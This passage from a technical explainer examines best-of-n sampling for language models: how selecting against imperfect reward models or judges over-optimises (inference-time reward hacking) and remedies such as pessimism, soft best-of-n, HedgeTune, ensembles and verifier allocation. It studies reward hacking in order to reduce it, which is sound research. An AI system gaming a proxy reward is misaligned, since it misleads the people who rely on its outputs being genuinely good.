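| 2 | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 50% | 70% |
| 3 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 90% |
| 4 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Accuracy on this prompt peaks at n = 2. If several completions have the same score, each gets the group's average label, which has the same effect as breaking ties at random. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) uses this rule to evaluate best-of-n for image generators.

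The estimate becomes less reliable as n approaches N. The top-scored completion appears in a fraction n/N of the groups and is selected in each of them, so with N = 100 and n = 64 it alone determines 64% of the prompt's estimate. The pool should therefore be several times larger than the largest n being considered.

The labels also have to be independent of the scores used for selection. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) studies judges whose scores vary from call to call. If 16 completions are equally good and each gets one score with a random error of standard deviation 1, the highest score is 1.77 too high on average. Using that score to measure quality would show an improvement that doesn't exist.

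Shah and Li propose collecting several scores for each completion. With three scores, the program picks a winner using two and measures it with the third, then repeats this until each score has been the measure once. The average of these measurements is an unbiased estimate for a system that selects using two scores. To evaluate a system that selects using all three, the developer needs a fresh score for the winner. Measuring the winner with a score that wasn't used to select it removes the effect of random errors, but not of a consistent bias such as a preference for long answers. Shah and Li tested the method only on simulated scores.

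A new estimate is needed when the base model or scorer changes. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) compared wrong answers from Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. At a fixed cut-off, 16 of 19 scorers accepted more wrong answers from the larger model. The pattern disappeared when each model had its own cut-off, set so that 90% of its correct answers passed. Unit tests have no cut-off to adjust in this way. The original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o.

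### Signs of over-optimisation

The average proxy score of the returned completions never falls as n grows, so a rising score is not evidence that quality has improved. If labelled quality stays flat or falls while the proxy score rises, that is a warning sign. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports the best quality each scorer reaches at any n up to 32, and its quality at n = 32. The difference is how far quality has fallen from its peak. Quality fell in this way for many scorers on MBPP+, the Python tasks that also caused problems in Gui and colleagues' tests.

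Another sign of over-optimisation is an odd feature that the winners share, such as unusual length, heavy formatting or the same opening phrase. A developer can look for one by comparing the winners at the largest n with ordinary completions. The feature may be harmless. For example, correct solutions are sometimes longer. The developer can use the labels to check whether completions with the feature are better than others with similar scores.

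### How accurate the curve needs to be

If a developer chooses n from the highest point on an estimated curve, that point may be high partly by luck. Error bars for individual points don't allow for this. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, instead calculate a band that contains the entire true curve with at least 95% probability, so it remains valid whichever n the developer chooses.

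The method samples two separate sequences of completions for each question. Because the question is the same, any difference in correctness between the two selected answers must come from sampling. The rate of disagreement thus measures sampling noise separately from differences between questions. Those differences made up about three quarters of the variance at n = 64. The method repeats this process until the band is narrow enough at every n, and stops extending the sequences to values of n where it is already narrow enough.

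It also needs few labels. As the program reads a sequence in order, it needs a label only when a completion beats every earlier score. The kth completion does so with probability 1/k, so a sequence of 64 needs

1 + 1/2 + … + 1/64 = 4.7

labels on average. In a test with 100 multiple-choice questions and n up to 64, a band of about ±3 percentage points took 79,133 completions and 6,160 labels. A standard fixed design would have needed 192,000 completions. At the prices Sarkar and Baichoo paid, the costs were $1.91 and $4.61.

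That band applies only to the 100 questions in the test. To cover new questions from the same source, their formula widens it by 20 points on each side for a test of 100 questions and by 6 for a test of 1,000. The formula is conservative, but it shows why a developer should collect many prompts instead of only adding completions to a few.

Sarkar and Baichoo also calculated curves for 185 combinations of questions, base model and scorer. The median curve came within about 3 points of its best value by n = 10. In a larger set of 217 combinations, no curve had fallen more than about 3 points below its earlier peak by n = 64. At these sizes, the usual reason to choose a small n is that more samples bring little benefit, not that they do serious harm.

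### What theory suggests about the best n

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) relates the best n to the base model's coverage coefficient and the scorer's error.

The coverage coefficient C compares the base model with an ideal model that gives the answers the developer wants. It is the ratio of an answer's probability under the ideal model to its probability under the base model, averaged over answers sampled from the ideal model. For example, if the base model is correct 10% of the time, and the ideal model gives the same correct answers in the same proportions but no wrong ones, every correct answer is ten times as likely under the ideal model, so C = 10. Unlike coverage, C doesn't depend on the number of samples.

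The scorer's mean squared error ε² is the average squared difference between its score and true quality, over ordinary completions from the base model. If both are on a scale from 0 to 1, and we leave out constants and logarithms, the expected quality of best-of-n falls short of the ideal model's by at most about

C/n + √(n × ε²)

The first term covers the risk that none of the n completions is as good as the ideal model's answers, and it shrinks as n grows. The second covers the scorer's mistakes. Best-of-n can make a completion at most n times as likely as it was under the base model, so the scorer's mean squared error on returned completions is at most n × ε², and its average error is at most √n × ε.

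The two terms are equal when C/n = ε√n, which gives

n = (C/ε)^(2/3)

With C = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is 100^(2/3), or about 22. Either reducing ε to 0.01 or raising C to 100 increases it to 100.

These numbers are only a rough guide. The largest possible shortfall is 1, and at n = 22 the two terms add up to 0.92, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. Minimising the sum instead of making its terms equal gives n = 34, and the missing constants could change either figure. The bound also allows for the worst case, in which the scorer's errors fall on the completions most likely to be selected. C varies between prompts, and the developer rarely knows C or ε. But the formula still shows that a larger n is worthwhile when good answers are rarer or the scorer is more accurate.

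Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, best-of-n can't avoid a shortfall of order ε^(2/3), even with the best n. Another method can reduce this to order ε. The difference largely disappears when answers are either right or wrong, as in most experiments in this field.

### Inference-time pessimism

Huang and colleagues' better method, inference-time pessimism, limits how much selection can favour any one completion. It gives each completion the weight

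max(0, (score − λ)/β)

Here λ is a cut-off that the program calculates for each prompt, and β is a setting that the developer chooses. With scores from 0 to 1, the procedure is:

1. Sample N completions and score them.
2. Find the λ at which the average weight is 1.
3. Go through the completions one at a time, and accept each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight, (1 − λ)/β.
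4. Return the first accepted completion, or one extra sample if none is accepted.

The weight is how many times more likely a completion is under the method than under the base model. Its maximum depends on β and stays about the same regardless of the number of samples. With best-of-n, the maximum is n, which is why a very large n can be harmful.

We can apply this to the worked example of over-optimisation. Suppose the 20% of completions that are correct score 0.8, the 0.5% that are wrong but misleading score 1.0, and the rest score 0.2. The table shows the results when N is large enough for the program to find λ accurately.

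| β | Correct | Misleading | Other wrong answers | Completions checked before one is accepted, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 200 |
| 0.01 | 88% | 12% | 0% | 24 |
| 0.1 | 97% | 3% | 0% | 7 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 1% | 60% | 2 |

With β = 0.1, accuracy stays at 97% as the number of samples grows, whereas best-of-1,000 is right only 0.7% of the time. If β is too small, the method returns only misleading answers, and if it is too large, the scores hardly matter. The developer still has to tune β on labelled data.

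Huang and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, using the small model Phi-3-Mini and up to 8,192 samples. The table gives the change in accuracy as a percentage of the base model's accuracy.

| Scorer | Best-of-8,192 | Inference-time pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM, 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

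Pessimism avoided the loss of accuracy with OASST, the smallest scorer, but the other differences were within the margins of error. The comparison also gave pessimism an advantage, because Huang and colleagues used the best β but didn't tune n for best-of-n. With OASST, the accuracy of best-of-n rose at first and fell only at larger n, so a smaller n would have avoided at least part of the loss.

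The method also depends on how far apart the scores are, not just their order. If a scorer's scores are more spread out on some prompts than on others, β would therefore need to vary by prompt.

### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n draws n completions and returns one at random, favouring those with higher scores. Completion i has probability

e^(score_i / T) / (sum of e^(score / T) over all n completions)

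where T is a temperature for the selection, separate from the sampling temperature. When T is close to 0, this is ordinary best-of-n. When T is very large, it returns a random completion. With T = 0.1, a score of 0.9 beats a score of 0.8 about 73% of the time.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, derive a limit on how far the method can move the output, measured by KL divergence. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the divergence can't exceed 1/T nats for any n. At T = 0.5 the limit is 2 nats, which best-of-n reaches with about 19 samples when every completion is rare.

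As n grows, the output distribution approaches a fixed distribution that multiplies each completion's base probability by e^(score/T), where T is the temperature, and rescales the results. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the KL divergence between the two distributions is at most sinh²(1/(2T))/n. This bound is 0.02 nats for T = 0.5 and n = 64. For T = 0.1, it takes about 55,000 samples to guarantee a divergence of at most 0.1 nats, so the output distribution at a low temperature can keep changing well beyond any practical n.

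In the worked example, the best temperature gives just under 87% accuracy when n is very large, compared with 97% for pessimism. Exponential weights favour the misleading score of 1.0 over the correct answers' 0.8 more strongly than pessimism's linear weights do.

Soft best-of-n also has a drawback when the scorer is good, because it sometimes returns a completion that the scorer correctly ranked lower. Aminian and colleagues found that soft best-of-n reduced over-optimisation most when the scorer was poor.

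### Tuning the strength of selection

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) introduces HedgeTune, which uses labelled data to find the best n or the best temperature for soft best-of-n. It first replaces each score with its percentile among the base model's completions. It then looks for the setting at which slightly stronger selection would leave average true quality unchanged. For soft best-of-n, this happens when percentile and quality have zero covariance among the returned completions, meaning that a higher score no longer predicts a better answer.

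Khalaf and colleagues rely on a theorem that true quality has at most one turning point as selection becomes stronger. They state it for any bounded measure of quality, but it needs a further condition. Gui and colleagues' result provides one: accuracy has at most one peak if the chance of being correct rises and then falls with the score. This condition fails if, for example, the correct completions are those in the bottom half by score and those between the 90th and 99th percentiles. The accuracy of best-of-n is then 59% at n = 1, 37% at n = 3 and 71% at n = 25, after which it falls towards zero. A search for a single turning point could settle on n = 3, the worst choice between 1 and 25. Plotting the full curve guards against this.

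In one test, Khalaf and colleagues made a scorer misleading for the top 5% of 60,000 responses to a single prompt. Tuned soft best-of-n had about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-n from roughly n = 50 onwards. In a second test, they trained small scorers on labels from a larger reward model and applied them to 12,600 responses for each of 800 prompts. A reward model, rather than people, measured true quality. Tuning found the peak in cases where quality rose and then fell, and the best setting was no selection when the scorer was wrong throughout.

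HedgeTune takes little computation, but it needs the same trusted labels as the procedure above. A developer who only wants to choose n can already read it from the estimated curve.

### Caution towards unfamiliar answers

A scorer is less reliable on text unlike its training data. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, therefore lower the scores of unusual completions. They train a small network to predict the scorer's internal representation of ordinary completions from the base model. Its predictions are poor on unfamiliar text, so the program calculates

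adjusted score = score − w × prediction error

and returns the completion with the highest result. The weight w sets how strongly to penalise unfamiliar text. Training requires prompts and sampled answers, but no labels.

The table gives accuracy with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and the OASST scorer. Each entry shows the best accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Benchmark | Scorer alone | Penalty alone | Scorer with penalty |
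|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The penalty greatly reduced the fall on GSM8K, but only when it had enough weight. Accuracy at n = 512 was 72.5% with a weight of 0.2 and 81.0% with a weight of 0.8, where 0 means using only the scorer and 1 means using only the penalty. The experimenters trained the penalty only on GSM8K, but it also helped on the other benchmarks. However, choosing the most familiar completion, using the penalty alone, always did better than using the scorer alone, and on MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard it also did better than combining the two. This shows that the scorer was poor on these tasks, so the gains may be smaller with a better one.

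Calculating the penalty takes about as much compute as scoring. It also requires access to the scorer's internal states, which rules out scorers that run as separate services. The method could reject a correct answer for taking an unusual approach. Yu, Wu and Block similarly criticise inference-time pessimism as too conservative because it treats all unusual responses alike.

### Several scorers

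An ensemble combines the scores of several scorers, so an error in one has less effect. Suppose five scorers rate two answers as follows.

| Answer | Scores | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.80, 0.75, 0.78, 0.82, 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Wrong | 0.99, 0.95, 0.97, 0.96, 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.20 |

Ranking the answers by their average score puts the wrong one first, while ranking them by the lowest score each one receives puts the correct one first. A third option is to subtract a multiple of the variance from the average, which penalises answers on which the scorers disagree.

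Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested all three with five small scorers and up to 12,500 samples. They trained the scorers on the same comparisons, labelled by a larger gold scorer, but with different random seeds. With accurate labels, none of the three over-optimised, and the final gold score was up to about 30% higher than with single scorers. When they reversed 25% of the labels, the improvement was up to about 75%. Averaging then over-optimised, but the other two methods did not.

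An ensemble can't correct a mistake that all its members share. If the fifth scorer had scored the wrong answer 0.94, all three rules would have chosen it. Shared mistakes are common even among separately developed judges. Iyengar analysed verdicts from eight language-model judges on wrong answers to MATH-500 and found that, for a third of these answers, at least six judges accepted the same wrong answer. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the results leave out the gold scorer's own errors.

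Five scorers take five times as much compute as one of the same size. In best-of-16 with equally large base and scoring models, using five scorers instead of one triples the total compute. Taking the lowest score can also reject a good answer because one scorer made a mistake.

### More samples or more checks

A developer with a fixed budget can generate more answers or check each one more thoroughly. Iyengar derives a formula for a program that returns a random accepted answer, or nothing if the verifier rejects them all. Let p be the chance that an answer is correct, and let the verifier accept correct answers with probability τ and wrong ones with probability f. With a = τp and s = τp + f(1 − p), the chance of returning a correct answer from n samples is

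(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer. As this chance approaches 1, success approaches a/s, the same limit that Stroebl and colleagues measured for unit tests. Better checking can raise that limit.

Suppose p = 30%, τ = 90% and f = 20%, and one verdict takes as much compute as one answer. The next table compares using one verdict per answer with using the majority of three verdicts, assuming the verdicts are independent.

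| Budget, in answers | One verdict each | Three verdicts each |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 58% (4 answers) | 48% (2 answers) |
| 16 | 65% (8 answers) | 67% (4 answers) |
| 32 | 66% (16 answers) | 78% (8 answers) |

Generating more answers helps more when the budget is small, but extra verdicts help more when it is large because they raise the limit from 66% to 80%.

Real verdicts aren't independent, and extra ones raise the limit only if they increase the ratio of the acceptance rate for correct answers to the rate for wrong ones. When Iyengar replaced one random judge with a majority of nine on MATH-500, acceptance rose by 5% in relative terms for wrong answers and only 3% for correct ones, so the extra verdicts brought no useful gain. On GPQA, acceptance of wrong answers fell by a quarter, and success with 64 samples rose by 4.8 percentage points.

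Iyengar's planning method, SPLIT, estimates these quantities from a labelled pilot, typically with 8 to 64 samples per task, and picks the allocation with the highest predicted success. On new tasks, at least one version of SPLIT was within 0.8 points of the best allocation in every setting. Every fixed rule Iyengar tested, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

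The best cut-off also depends on n. For an agent repairing software, a cut-off of 0.5 reduced the share of tasks solved in one attempt from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the agent had no second attempt after rejecting a correct patch. SPLIT used no cut-off with one attempt, a lenient cut-off with two, and a stricter one with four or more.

### Filtering before ranking

A developer can also combine the methods by applying a threshold filter to finished answers and then running best-of-n on those that pass. For example, a safety classifier could reject unacceptable answers before a helpfulness scorer picks the best of four. If a share a of completions passes, collecting n of them takes n/a samples on average. The KL divergences add up to at most

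ln(1/a) + ln n − (n − 1)/n

With a = 0.5 and n = 4, this is 1.33 nats, about the same as for best-of-9.

Combining a filter with best-of-n sampling works best when the filter catches mistakes that the ranking scorer misses. Suppose that, in the worked example, a separate filter accepts 90% of correct completions, half of the ordinary wrong ones and 10% of the misleading ones. Choosing the best of 16 accepted completions then takes about 28 samples and gives 98% accuracy, compared with 87% for plain best-of-28. If the filter accepts every misleading completion, accuracy is 87% and the filter brings no benefit.

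Some systems use similar two-stage methods, such as Sunkaraneni and colleagues' method for software patches. But direct evidence is lacking on whether a threshold filter followed by a small best-of-n beats plain best-of-n with the same compute. Iyengar analyses accepting answers and ranking them as separate options. A developer can test the combination on an existing labelled pool by removing the completions that fail the filter, applying the estimator to the rest and including the rejected samples in the compute total.
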